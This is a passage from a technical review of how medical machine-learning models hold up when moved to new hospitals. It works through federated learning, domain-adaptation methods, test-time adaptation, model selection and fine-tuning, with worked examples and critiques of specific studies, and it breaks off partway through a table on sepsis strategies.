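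For diabetic eye disease, Banerjee and colleagues list four specialised methods that did not significantly beat pooled training when each of four datasets served in turn as the target. One method was more accurate than pooled training on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points (p = 0.09). With so few datasets, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the method has no benefit.

Newer methods for the same task use text as well as images, which makes comparisons harder. *A Text-Guided Lesion Mining Vision–Language Ordinal Classification Framework for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* reports an average accuracy of 58.6% on left-out datasets, 4 points above an earlier method. The paper takes the earlier results from a published benchmark instead of rerunning those methods. DomainBed is a reason to be cautious about such comparisons, because better tuning or a better pretrained model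 could account for part of the gain.

In *MedPro-DG*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a special training objective on a model that combines scans with clinical data, which few studies have done. They predicted whether head and neck cancer would return near its original site, using CT scans and six clinical variables, such as age, tumour stage and treatment. The data covered 562 patients at six centres, and each centre was the target once. The training loss pulls together the embeddings of patients from different centres who have the same outcome, and pushes apart those of patients with different outcomes.

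The average AUROC was 0.743, compared with 0.730 for the best rival. The researchers tried six weights for the new loss. The best one gave 0.743, but three of the others gave averages below 0.730. If the researchers chose the weight from these test results, the comparison is biased towards their method. One centre also had only 19 patients, six of whom had a recurrence, so its AUROC is very uncertain. The small advantage therefore doesn't prove that the new loss helps multimodal models at new hospitals.

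### Federated learning

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from merging their records. Federated learning trains a joint model while each hospital keeps its own. The standard procedure, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it for a short time on its own patients.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed parameters and its number of patients.
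4. The server averages the parameters, giving larger hospitals more weight, and starts the next round.

If hospital k has n_k of the N patients and returns parameters w_k, the new model is

w = Σ (n_k / N) w_k

If three hospitals with 8,000, 1,500 and 500 patients return values of 0.50, 0.70 and 1.10 for one parameter, the average weighted by patient count is 0.56, close to the largest hospital's value. Patient records never leave the hospitals, but the parameters can still reveal information about those records, so some systems add random noise or encrypt the updates. Long periods of local training between rounds of averaging can make the hospitals' models diverge, especially if their patients differ.

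Federated learning lets a model train on data from more hospitals, but it doesn't by itself make the model less sensitive to differences between them. At best, a federated model should perform about as well as one trained on the same data pooled together. *Predicting blood transfusion after ICU admission in five databases* (Schwinn, Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120,683 patients from the US, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Germany. The researchers trained pooled and federated models on four databases and tested them on the fifth. They also trained models on single databases and tested each on the other four. They simulated the federation on their own computers.

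Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Guessing would score about 0.20, because the researchers sampled patients so that 20% in each database had a transfusion. On outside databases, the average AUPRC was 0.74 for both pooled and federated training and 0.66 for models trained on a single database. But the federated results varied more, from 0.45 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for pooled training.

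The federated model's predicted risks were also poor. Its Brier score was 0.28 to 0.29, worse than the 0.16 it would have scored by giving every patient a risk of 20%. It ranked patients reasonably well on average, but a hospital would have to recalibrate it before using the risks. Fixing the transfusion rate at 20% everywhere also probably made the test easier, because the rate would differ between real hospitals.

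## Adapting with unlabelled data from the new hospital

Most hospitals have large archives of scans and records that nobody has labelled for the model's task. Unsupervised domain adaptation adjusts a model using such data from the new hospital, usually together with labelled source data. Most tests have used image-only models, but a few recent ones have used models that combine several kinds of patient data.

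### What unlabelled data can reveal

Unlabelled X-rays from a target hospital show what its images look like, but not which patients have pneumonia. Ben-David and colleagues published a formula in 2010 that separates these two kinds of information. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for any yes/no rule that a model could learn. Apart from a small term for chance variation,

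target error ≤ source error + distance between hospitals + error of the best shared rule

The source error is the share of source patients the rule gets wrong, which developers can measure because they have the labels. The distance is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules, between how often the two rules disagree on source patients and how often they disagree on target patients. Measuring it requires no labels because it compares rules with each other, not with diagnoses. The last term is the total error of the best shared rule, which is the rule with the lowest total error at the two hospitals. Measuring that total requires target labels.

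Suppose a pneumonia rule is wrong for 8% of source patients. The pair of rules whose disagreement rate changes most between the hospitals disagrees on 5% of source patients and 17% of target patients, so the distance is 0.12. If the best shared rule is wrong for 3% of patients at each hospital, the original rule's target error is at most 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.26.

At the target, the rule can be wrong about a case only if the best shared rule is wrong or the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most 0.12 higher at the target than at the source, where they can disagree about a case only if one of them is wrong.

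The 0.26 is an upper bound, so the real error may be much lower. A new scanner mainly increases the distance, while a different definition of sepsis increases the last term. Most adaptation methods reduce the distance by training the encoder to give source and target patients similar embeddings, but they cannot detect whether this increases the last term.

### Three ways to align embeddings

At each training step, the model receives some labelled source patients and some unlabelled target patients. Training minimises

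classification loss on source patients + λ × alignment loss

where λ sets the strength of the alignment. The methods differ in the second loss.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of embeddings within and between hospitals. It usually measures the similarity of embeddings a and b by

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The loss is

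MMD² = average k within source + average k within target − 2 × average k between source and target

In a simple example, each embedding is a single number and σ = 1, with two source patients at 0 and 1 and two target patients at 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.80 within each hospital and 0.22 between them, so the loss is 1.16. If the encoder moves the target patients to 1 and 2, the loss falls to 0.43, and if it moves them to 0 and 1, the loss is zero. The choice of σ matters because a very small value gives almost every pair a similarity near zero. *A Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Framework for Medical Image Classification Using RKHS-MMD* (2026) describes a later version that combines several similarity functions and applies the loss in several layers of the network.

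CORAL, which Rockenschaub and colleagues used to align source hospitals with each other, compares covariance matrices. These record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The loss is

CORAL = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / 4d²

where d is the number of features and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If two features each have a variance of 1 at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0.8 at the source and 0.2 at the target, the matrices differ by 0.6 in two entries and the loss is 0.72 / 16 = 0.045. This loss ignores averages, so a scanner that added the same amount to everyone's embedding would not change it. Some versions therefore match the averages too. Even then, two hospitals can have the same averages and covariances but differently shaped distributions.

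Adversarial alignment adds a second classifier that predicts which hospital a patient came from. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). If D(z) is the predicted probability that embedding z comes from the source, the hospital loss is

L_hospital = −average of log D(z) over source patients − average of log(1 − D(z)) over target patients

Each training step works as follows:

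1. The encoder computes embeddings for patients from both hospitals.
2. The disease classifier predicts the source labels, and the hospital classifier predicts everyone's hospital.
3. Training adjusts the hospital classifier to lower L_hospital.
4. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the disease loss minus λ × L_hospital, which makes the hospital harder to identify.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the hospital classifier allows both adjustments to be made in one pass through the network. The layer leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. A hospital classifier that always gives the correct hospital a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.21, while one that can only guess has a loss of 1.39.

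A high loss from the hospital classifier doesn't prove that the embeddings match, since the classifier may be weak. Training can also be unstable, because steps 3 and 4 push the same loss in opposite directions. When Bouaziz and colleagues adapted X-ray models from NIH to Stanford images, they changed the adversarial strength on a schedule and monitored the whole training run for instability.

All three methods need source and target data in the same place, which privacy rules may forbid. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes SHOT, one of the first methods to adapt a trained model without source data. Developers can also use alignment losses when the target hospital has some labels, as the next section describes for sepsis.

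### Translating images between hospitals

Image translation changes the images instead of the embeddings. Developers train one network, a generator, to convert source images into the target's style, and a second to distinguish converted images from real target ones. Many systems also include a generator that converts the images back, with a training penalty for any difference from the originals. The developers then convert the labelled source images, keep their labels and train a diagnostic model on the result. They can also convert each target image to the source style before applying the existing model, as in the London brain-scan experiment described earlier.

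*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) describes two such systems for detecting pneumonia. TUNA-Net uses unlabelled chest X-rays of children to make adult X-rays resemble them, and it recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. CX-DaGAN first selects the source images most similar to the target, then converts them to resemble a small target dataset.

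Translating images into the target hospital's style can also alter signs of disease. If 10% of source images and 40% of target images show pneumonia, cloudy lungs are a clue that an image is a real target image rather than a translated one. The generator can then make its images more convincing by adding cloudiness to healthy lungs, even though they are still labelled "healthy". DeGrave and colleagues' image generator did change the cloudiness of the lungs, which was useful for studying shortcuts but would make labels wrong in a training set.

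### The prevalence limit

Aligning embeddings can also cause errors when disease rates differ between hospitals. If two hospitals' embeddings have the same distribution, any yes/no rule based on them flags the same share of patients at both. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease at the source and 10% at the target. A rule that is perfect at the source would flag 40% of patients at both hospitals, so it would wrongly flag at least 30% of target patients.

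| Share flagged at both hospitals | Lowest possible source error | Lowest possible target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The source and target error rates always add up to at least 0.30, the difference in prevalence. Because only the source data has labels, training tends to produce the result in the first row, where all the errors are on the target data.

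Zhao and colleagues used information theory to prove a general limit of this kind. Their limit is looser, guaranteeing only that the sum is at least 0.046 for these prevalences, but it also covers imperfect alignment. They tested the idea with DANN on three sets of digit images, two handwritten and one of photographed house numbers, in which the digits occur at different rates. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first few training steps and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising.

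The limit applies when both hospitals use the same rule with the same threshold. Aligned embeddings might still rank patients at the new hospital correctly, and a higher threshold there would then remove the false alarms. But alignment does not guarantee a correct ranking.

Alignment can fail even when prevalence is equal. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a measurement lies between −1 and 0 at the source hospital and between 1 and 2 at the target. Patients are ill if they fall in the upper half of the source range or the lower half of the target range, so the rule "between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every patient correctly at both hospitals. An encoder that adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value aligns the hospitals perfectly. But the ill patients are now in the upper half of the shared range at the source and the lower half at the target, so any rule's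 error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1. The encoder reduces the distance in Ben-David's bound to zero but raises the last term from 0 to 1.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the embeddings within each outcome group instead of over all patients. One way to approach this is to reweight the source patients before aligning the embeddings. For example, giving each ill source patient a weight of 0.25 and each healthy one a weight of 1.5 lowers the source prevalence from 40% to 10%. The developers need to estimate the target prevalence to choose these weights. The label-shift methods described earlier may estimate it wrongly if a new scanner has changed the images, and such changes are the usual reason for adapting.

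### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using only the patients it is about to score. One common method updates the network's normalisation layers, which compute

output = γ × (feature − μ) / s + β

where μ and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. The method replaces them with values from the current batch of target patients. If a new scanner adds the same amount to the feature for everyone, the new μ cancels it.

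The new mean is unreliable when it is calculated from few patients. Its typical error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients, so it is half a standard deviation with four patients and a tenth with 100. In a small batch, a patient's predicted risk therefore depends on who else is in the batch. Image networks also average over positions within each image, but positions in the same image are too similar to make up for having few patients.

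A change in disease prevalence causes errors even in large batches. Suppose both hospitals use the same scanner, and a feature averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In training, half the patients were ill, so the mean was 1 and the model flagged anyone above it, including 16% of healthy patients. At the new hospital, 5% are ill and the mean is 0.1. After the update, the model flags anyone above 0.1, including 46% of healthy patients, so it would have been more accurate without the update.

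A second method minimises the entropy of the predictions:

entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, and it falls from 0.69 for a predicted risk of 0.5 to 0.06 for a risk of 0.99 or 0.01. A method called Tent minimises entropy by adjusting only γ and β in the normalisation layers, which makes predictions more confident. The underlying assumption is that a well-adapted model makes few uncertain predictions.

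But lowering entropy can make a prediction worse. If an ill patient has a predicted risk of 0.30, lowering it to 0.10 reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.33. When a disease is rare, most patients in a batch are healthy, and at 2% prevalence more than a third of batches of 50 contain no ill patient. The model can reach almost zero entropy by predicting "healthy" for everyone, a failure called collapse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) is about avoiding this in medical imaging.

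Other methods adjust the input image or the outputs. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 methods on seven kinds of images, including MRI, CT and pathology. The task is to outline structures in an image, so the results may not apply to diagnosis. *Histopath-C* (Vargas Hakim, Osowiechi and colleagues, 2026) tests pathology models that combine images and text by adding artificial staining changes, contamination, blur and noise to existing images. Such artificial changes can understate the loss of accuracy, as they did in Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell study.

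### Camelyon17 and WILDS

The best-known test of unlabelled data across hospitals is *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021). It trained networks to classify small patches of lymph-node slides as tumour or normal tissue, using the Camelyon17 collection from five hospitals. Three hospitals supplied the labelled training data, one supplied labels for choosing settings, and the fifth was the target. The adaptation methods also received 600,030 unlabelled patches from the target hospital. The table ranks the methods by accuracy at the target hospital and gives the standard deviation across repeated training runs, in percentage points.

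| Method | Target accuracy | Variation between runs | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV pretraining | 91.4% | 2.0 | 92.3% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 1.7 | 93.2% |
| Ordinary training with augmentation | 82.0% | 7.4 | 90.6% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 6.6 | 90.4% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 4.9 | 91.3% |
| Ordinary training, no augmentation | 70.8% | 7.2 | 85.8% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 9.2 | 86.9% |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 8.2 | 91.3% |

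Augmentation, which here includes random colour changes, raised target accuracy by 11.2 points without using any target data. All six adaptation methods also used augmentation, but four of them did worse than ordinary training with augmentation. CORAL did 4.1 points worse, which is a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

The two successful methods, SwAV and Noisy Student, don't try to make the hospitals indistinguishable. SwAV first learns from unlabelled images by assigning altered versions of the same patch to the same cluster, then trains on the source labels. Its accuracy at the target was within a point of its accuracy at the source. Noisy Student trains a "teacher" on the labelled data, uses its predictions as labels for the target images, trains a "student" on both sets, and repeats the process. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch also train on the model's own predictions,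 but update those predictions at every step from the start. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that these updates lower accuracy because early mistakes become training labels.

Self-supervised pretraining is now the standard way to build pathology foundation models, so a hospital that uses one already has part of SwAV's advantage. However, the result comes from a single target hospital and one fairly simple task.

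Unlabelled data helped much less outside image classification. Extra language-model pretraining gave no gain on two collections of online comments and product reviews, and every adaptation method did worse than ordinary training on molecules. The successful image methods rely on altering an image without changing its label. This is harder with notes or laboratory values, where changing one word or number can change the diagnosis, so the Camelyon17 results are weak evidence of how well these methods would work on the other inputs of a multimodal model.

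### Tests with several kinds of patient data

In *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients' kidney cancer would return within a year of surgery at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. The target was 379 patients from 2017 to 2022 with five kinds of data: clinical and pathology findings, counts of health-record codes, findings from CT reports, measurements from the CT images, and features combining image and text. The source was 5,674 patients from 2000 to 2016, in three groups that each lacked some of these kinds of data. Only the clinical and pathology findings were available for everyone.

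The method works in four steps:

1. It estimates the target's recurrence rate from the clinical and pathology findings.
2. It reweights the source patients to match that rate.
3. It finds combinations of the other data that vary most closely with the clinical findings in target patients, and maps each source group's available data onto them.
4. It combines the evidence from the aligned data with the estimated recurrence rate to predict each patient's risk.

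Reweighting has to come before alignment because the covariance between data types depends partly on the recurrence rate. Suppose two measurements are unrelated among patients with the same outcome, but each averages two units higher in patients whose cancer returns. Their covariance over all patients is 4 × r × (1 − r), where r is the recurrence rate. This gives 0.60 at the source's rate of 18.2% and 0.78 at the target's rate of 26.4%. Aligning without reweighting would therefore treat a difference in recurrence rate as a difference in how the data types relate.

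| Measure at the target | Adapted model | XGBoost, no adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| Gap between average predicted risk and actual rate | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Brier improvement over giving everyone the average risk | 42% | 35% |
| Average precision | 0.706 | 0.756 |

XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, matched the adapted model at ranking patients by AUROC and did better by average precision, which puts more weight on the highest-risk patients. The clear benefit of adaptation was better calibration. XGBoost's calibration gap of 0.085 is close to the 0.082 rise in the recurrence rate, so a simple prevalence correction might have removed much of it, but the researchers did not apply one.

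The test also used later data from the same health system, not data from a new hospital. Physicians had confirmed the outcome for only 18 of the 379 target patients, and an algorithm assigned the other outcomes. The scores therefore mostly measure agreement with that algorithm.

*SurvTTA*, by Zhao, Deng and Li, tests transfer between hospitals for models that predict survival in head and neck cancer from PET scans, CT scans and clinical variables. Test-time adaptation makes several altered copies of each patient's scans. It then trains the model to predict consistent risks across the copies, keep patients in the same order, and produce similar embeddings for each scan type separately. Only the normalisation layers change. Results are reported as the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

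| Adaptation, averaged over three target hospitals | C-index |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Training on the model's own predictions, all parameters | 45.6% |
| Training on the model's own predictions, normalisation layers only | 69.5% |
| SurvTTA, each batch used once and discarded | 70.1% |
| SurvTTA, repeated passes over the target patients | 71.2% |

Adjusting every parameter with the model's own predictions (second row) made a useful model worse than guessing. Restricting the same method to the normalisation layers gave most of SurvTTA's gain. A version of SurvTTA that only aligned the embeddings within each scan type reached 70.5%, so its other parts added little.

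On a second dataset with 224 patients at four hospitals, SurvTTA's gains were 12.5 and 16.7 points, depending on the source hospital. These larger gains are less reliable. Every published score at one target hospital is a multiple of 10%, which suggests it had only about ten comparable pairs of patients. That hospital's rise from 80% to 100% accounts for 6.7 of the 12.5 points, and its rise from 50% to 80% accounts for 10 of the 16.7. The method also adapted on batches of only four patients, a risk it limits by changing few parameters and undoing updates when the loss changes abnormally. Larger hospitals would provide a better test.

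*Bridging radiology and pathology* (2026) reports a higher score, a mean AUROC of 0.90 on datasets left out of training, for a breast-cancer system that handles both mammograms and pathology slides. The drop in AUROC was 0.03, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for other methods. The mammograms came from CBIS-DDSM and INbreast, and the slides from BACH and CAMELYON. These separate public collections do not pair a woman's mammogram with her own slide, although the paper describes its alignment of the two image types as "patient-level". The result is therefore evidence that one network can handle both kinds of image, but it does not test whether combining a patient's mammogram and slide improves the diagnosis. The system also uses MixStyle and invariant risk minimisation, so the 0.90 does not measure the effect of its test-time adaptation alone.

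### Choosing a model without target labels

Developers can vary the adaptation method, its strength and the length of training, so they end up with many candidate models. A hospital without labels cannot test them all and keep the best. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects accuracy in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*. They used ten adaptation methods, including MMD and DANN, for 11 transfers between datasets of brain MRI, chest X-rays or retinal images, and saved over 80,000 models. They then applied 13 rules that choose a model without target labels, for example by its loss on source patients or the confidence of its predictions on target patients. The table gives balanced accuracy at the target, averaged over the 11 transfers.

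| How the researchers chose the adapted model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| With all the target labels | 84.5% |
| With 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the other images | 79.5% |
| With the best label-free rule for each transfer | 78.2% |
| By averaging the predictions of models chosen by all the rules | 78.0% |
| With 5 labelled brain scans, or 1% of the other images | 74.8% |

Models trained on labelled target data averaged 87.5%. Adaptation looks almost as good when researchers use target labels to choose, but without those labels the score falls by more than six points, to 78.2%. Even that figure is too favourable, because identifying the best rule for each transfer also requires target labels. Averaging doesn't require them and did nearly as well overall, but on one chest X-ray transfer it scored 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best single rule.

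No rule for ranking adapted models was reliable in every case. One rule ranked the versions of one adaptation method almost correctly (rank correlation 0.88) but partly reversed the order for another method (−0.42). In a transfer between two phases of an Alzheimer's study, loss on source patients ranked the versions of one method moderately well (0.57) but did not help in comparing different methods (−0.04).

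The same transfer shows how choosing models with target labels can exaggerate the benefit of adaptation. When the researchers did this, the best adapted model scored 93.2% and the best unadapted one 88.2%, a gain of five points. They also reported results for eight rules that choose models without target labels. Under five of these rules, the adapted model beat the unadapted one chosen by the same rule by 0.1 to 6.8 points, and under the other three it was 1.0 to 3.8 points worse. These eight rules were the best at choosing adapted models, so results from the full set of rules may be less favourable to adaptation.

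Some of the gap is probably luck. The brain-scan test sets had only about 100 people each, so an accuracy near 90% would typically be off by three points by chance. Choosing the best of more than 1,000 models on those same people also favours models that happened to do well. But the gap was also 8.0 points on one transfer between large chest X-ray collections, where luck matters less. Some transfers, such as those from adults to children or from one type of retinal image to another, resemble a move to a new hospital less closely than others. Every model also uses only a single kind of image.

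Xiong and colleagues, who measured the effect of tuning with target labels, report that earlier medical evaluations mostly left out this selection step. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on labelled data from a separate hospital, which keeps target labels out of tuning but requires data many developers don't have. Wang and colleagues hid the target labels during both training and tuning. Zhao, Deng and Li list SurvTTA's settings without explaining how they chose them, and Zhu and colleagues looked at some target patients before their final test of DISCERN. Knowledge of the target hospital could therefore have raised the scores in these last two studies.

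## Fine-tuning and retraining with local labels

Besides choosing between adapted models, a hospital with labelled patients of its own can train a new model from scratch, merge its data with the source data, or continue training an imported model. Researchers call the last option transfer learning, and PRISM is its main multimodal test. Most of the other evidence comes from models that use only images or only health records.

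### How transfer learning works

Transfer learning usually has three steps:

1. Developers pretrain a network on a large dataset, with or without labels.
2. The target hospital copies the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and replaces the final layer if it wants to predict a different outcome.
3. The hospital continues training on its own labelled patients.

In step 3, the hospital decides which weights to change. The least demanding option is to train only the final layer, which turns the embedding into a prediction, and freeze the rest. This needs few labels, but it can't recover information that the frozen layers have discarded. In the earlier example, an X-ray score was no longer related to the disease at the new hospital, while a laboratory score still predicted it. If the frozen layers pass on the two scores separately, a new final layer can give the X-ray score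 zero weight and reach an AUROC of 0.76. If they pass on only the sum, no final layer can exceed 0.69.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes small changes throughout the network. It keeps each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + (α / r) × B A

A 2,560 × 2,560 matrix W contains about 6.6 million numbers. With r = 16, B and A together contain 81,920, or 1.25% as many, and training adjusts only those. The constant α scales the change.

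The most thorough choice is to update every weight, starting from the imported values. Some papers call this full fine-tuning and others call it retraining. The word "fine-tuning" alone can mean any of the three choices, which matters when comparing the studies below.

A method that works well for transferring a network to a new task may not work for transferring it to a new hospital, and vice versa. When a network trained to recognise animals in photographs is retrained to find pneumonia, the task changes and the old features may be irrelevant. A sepsis network moved from Boston to Bern still has the same task, but the measurements, patients and labels have changed.

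### Forgetting and overfitting

Updating many weights with data from few patients leads to overfitting, because a large network can memorise a few dozen cases instead of learning what they have in common. Long training also overwrites what the network learned from the source data, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting can be useful. For example, at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, the model should no longer treat having a lactate test as a sign of severe illness. But the model may also lose its ability to recognise a rare disease that has hardly any local cases.

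One way to balance the two risks is to penalise distance from the imported weights:

minimise local loss + λ × ‖weights − imported weights‖²

Setting λ to 0 lets the model fit the local patients without restriction, while a very large λ leaves it unchanged. Low learning rates and early stopping also limit how much the model changes.

For a single coefficient in a linear model, this penalty gives a weighted average of the imported value and the local estimate. In the earlier calculation about training on several hospitals, the link between a laboratory value and death varied between hospitals with a variance of 0.09, so the expected squared difference between two hospitals is 0.18. An estimate from n local patients has an expected squared error of 9/n. The average has the smallest expected squared error when the local estimate has a weight of 0.18 / (0.18 + 9/n).

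| Local patients | Error, imported value | Error, local estimate | Error, best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

With 10 patients, averaging the local estimate with the imported value cuts the local estimate's error from 0.90 to 0.15. With 50, the average has half the error of either value alone, and with 5,000 the imported value adds almost nothing. A network estimates many links at once, so it needs far more patients before it can do without the imported weights.

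### How many labels pretraining saves

For years, medical image models usually started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Transfusion*, found that this helped little on two large medical imaging tasks, and that small, simple networks did about as well as the standard large ones. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) summarises the experiments, which used chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and points to the mismatch between everyday and medical images. Dataset size may matter too, since imported weights also help little in the calculation above when labels are plentiful.

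Developers then began pretraining on unlabelled medical images. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes one such method, REMEDIS, and tests it on data from new sites with none or all of the local labels. On one task, REMEDIS's AUROC fell from 0.902 on source data to 0.731 at the new site without local labels, and rose to 0.816 with them. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 0.685 at the new site without local labels and 0.761 with them, so local labels helped more than better pretraining did. In all four tasks with published scores for both networks, the ImageNet network with all the local labels beat REMEDIS with none. The 2023 journal version reports that REMEDIS needed between 1% and 33% of the local data to match ordinary networks retrained on all of it.

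Similar methods exist for health records. NYUTron, a language model published in 2023, was pretrained on notes from a New York health system and then fine-tuned to predict outcomes such as readmission. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a model pretrained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients and moved it to a children's hospital in Toronto and the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. For each of eight outcomes, including death in hospital and low blood sugar, they trained only a logistic regression on the model's embeddings. They also tried continued pretraining, which first trains the whole model further on the target hospital's unlabelled records. The table gives average AUROCs.

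| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, new final layer | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, continued pretraining and new final layer | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the gains with continued pretraining were statistically significant. With it, 128 labelled examples per task were enough to match gradient boosting trained on all the labels. Continued pretraining also needed 60–90% fewer patients than pretraining a new local model to the same standard, even though the Stanford model lacked many local codes. In Toronto, the Stanford model processed about half as many coded events as a model pretrained there.

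Collecting 128 labeled examples takes more work than it sounds, because half of them were patients who had the outcome. Only 216 of 37,960 Toronto patients died in hospital, so finding 64 deaths would take about 11,200 patients. Deaths are easy to find in a database, but a diagnosis that an expert has to confirm would take much more work. Gradient boosting was still the best model at both hospitals for predicting a long stay, which depends on local discharge habits as well as on illness.

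### PRISM at Stanford

PRISM combines ECGs with structured health records, so Shafiq and colleagues' Stanford experiment tests how well a multimodal model transfers. In Boston, they first trained the encoders and then used LoRA to adapt MedGemma, a medical language model with four billion parameters. When they connected the trained encoders to a frozen MedGemma instead, the Boston AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.822.

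PRISM also has a bank of earlier patients. For each new patient, it finds the three with the most similar health records and the three with the most similar ECGs. It averages the embeddings in each group and gives the language model the two averages, but not the earlier patients' outcomes. A new hospital can therefore replace the Boston patients in the bank with its own without labels or training.

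| Model tested at Stanford | Trained on Stanford labels? | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, unchanged | No | 0.784 | 0.751–0.814 |
| PRISM, Stanford patient bank | No | 0.786 | 0.754–0.815 |
| Gradient boosting | Yes | 0.823 | 0.796–0.851 |
| PRISM, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.861 | 0.834–0.887 |

Replacing the bank made almost no difference, while fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.077. Fine-tuning used 49,120 training records, each pairing a patient with one yes/no question, and took under two and a half hours on two high-end processors.

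The intervals for fine-tuned and unchanged PRISM don't overlap, so the benefit of fine-tuning is clear. The intervals for fine-tuned PRISM and gradient boosting overlap between 0.834 and 0.851, but the two models could still differ, because they were scored on the same patients and their errors are probably related. An interval for the difference itself would show whether they do. The published intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, but that is probably small, since three runs in Boston had a standard deviation of only 0.003.

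The overall AUROC is the average of four equally weighted groups of tasks, so at Stanford one task on admission to intensive care counts as much as 297 diagnoses. The overall Boston and Stanford scores also cover different tasks, but the paper gives separate Boston scores for the nine Stanford tasks that are not diagnoses. The table below averages the scores for those nine tasks, so its first three rows compare the same outcomes at both hospitals.

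| Tasks | PRISM in Boston | PRISM at Stanford, unchanged | PRISM at Stanford, fine-tuned | Gradient boosting at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (4) | 0.912 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 0.751 |
| Admission to intensive care within 24 hours (1) | 0.922 | 0.819 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| Death (4) | 0.962 | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Diagnoses (297) | not matched | 0.709 | 0.845 | 0.701 |

The drop was much larger for deterioration (0.20) than for death (0.06). Fine-tuning recovered most of the loss for death but less than a third for deterioration. Some of the Boston scores are imprecise. For example, the perfect score of 1.0 for death in hospital comes from 18 records.

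Diagnoses account for about 93% of fine-tuned PRISM's overall lead over gradient boosting. In the other three groups, the two models scored within 0.02 of each other. PRISM's advantage for diagnoses may come from what it learned in Boston about diseases with few Stanford cases, or from training one network on all the questions together. Training the same network on Stanford data alone would separate these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include such a model. A hospital interested only in death or admission to intensive care would have gained little by using PRISM instead of a much simpler local model.

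The single-lead ECG makes the results harder to interpret. Training PRISM in Boston without the current ECG lowered AUROC by only 0.016, so losing the ECG's information would explain little of the Stanford drop. But a distorted input can do more damage than a missing one, as in the earlier X-ray example. Part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from PRISM adapting to a single lead copied into twelve channels, a problem that a hospital with twelve-lead ECGs wouldn't have. Testing the unchanged model at Stanford with the ECG blanked out would show how much harm the copied lead did.

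The patient bank became more important after fine-tuning. Blanking it out lowered the fine-tuned model's AUROC to 0.830, barely above gradient boosting, and filling it with random patients gave 0.828. Both changes applied only at test time. A model fine-tuned without a bank might have scored above 0.830, so the bank's true contribution could be smaller than it appears.

### Comparing strategies for sepsis

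The most systematic comparison of ways to use local labels is *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026), which uses only health records. The study used 216,536 intensive-care stays from two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, and from HiRID, a database from Bern, Switzerland. It tested three types of network that predict sepsis six hours ahead. It compared five strategies, one of which has two versions, across four transfers between the Swiss and American databases, using between 5% and 100% of the target database's training data.

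| Strategy | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Direct use | Applied the source network unchanged |
| Transfer learning: fine-tuning | Trained only the final layers on target patients |
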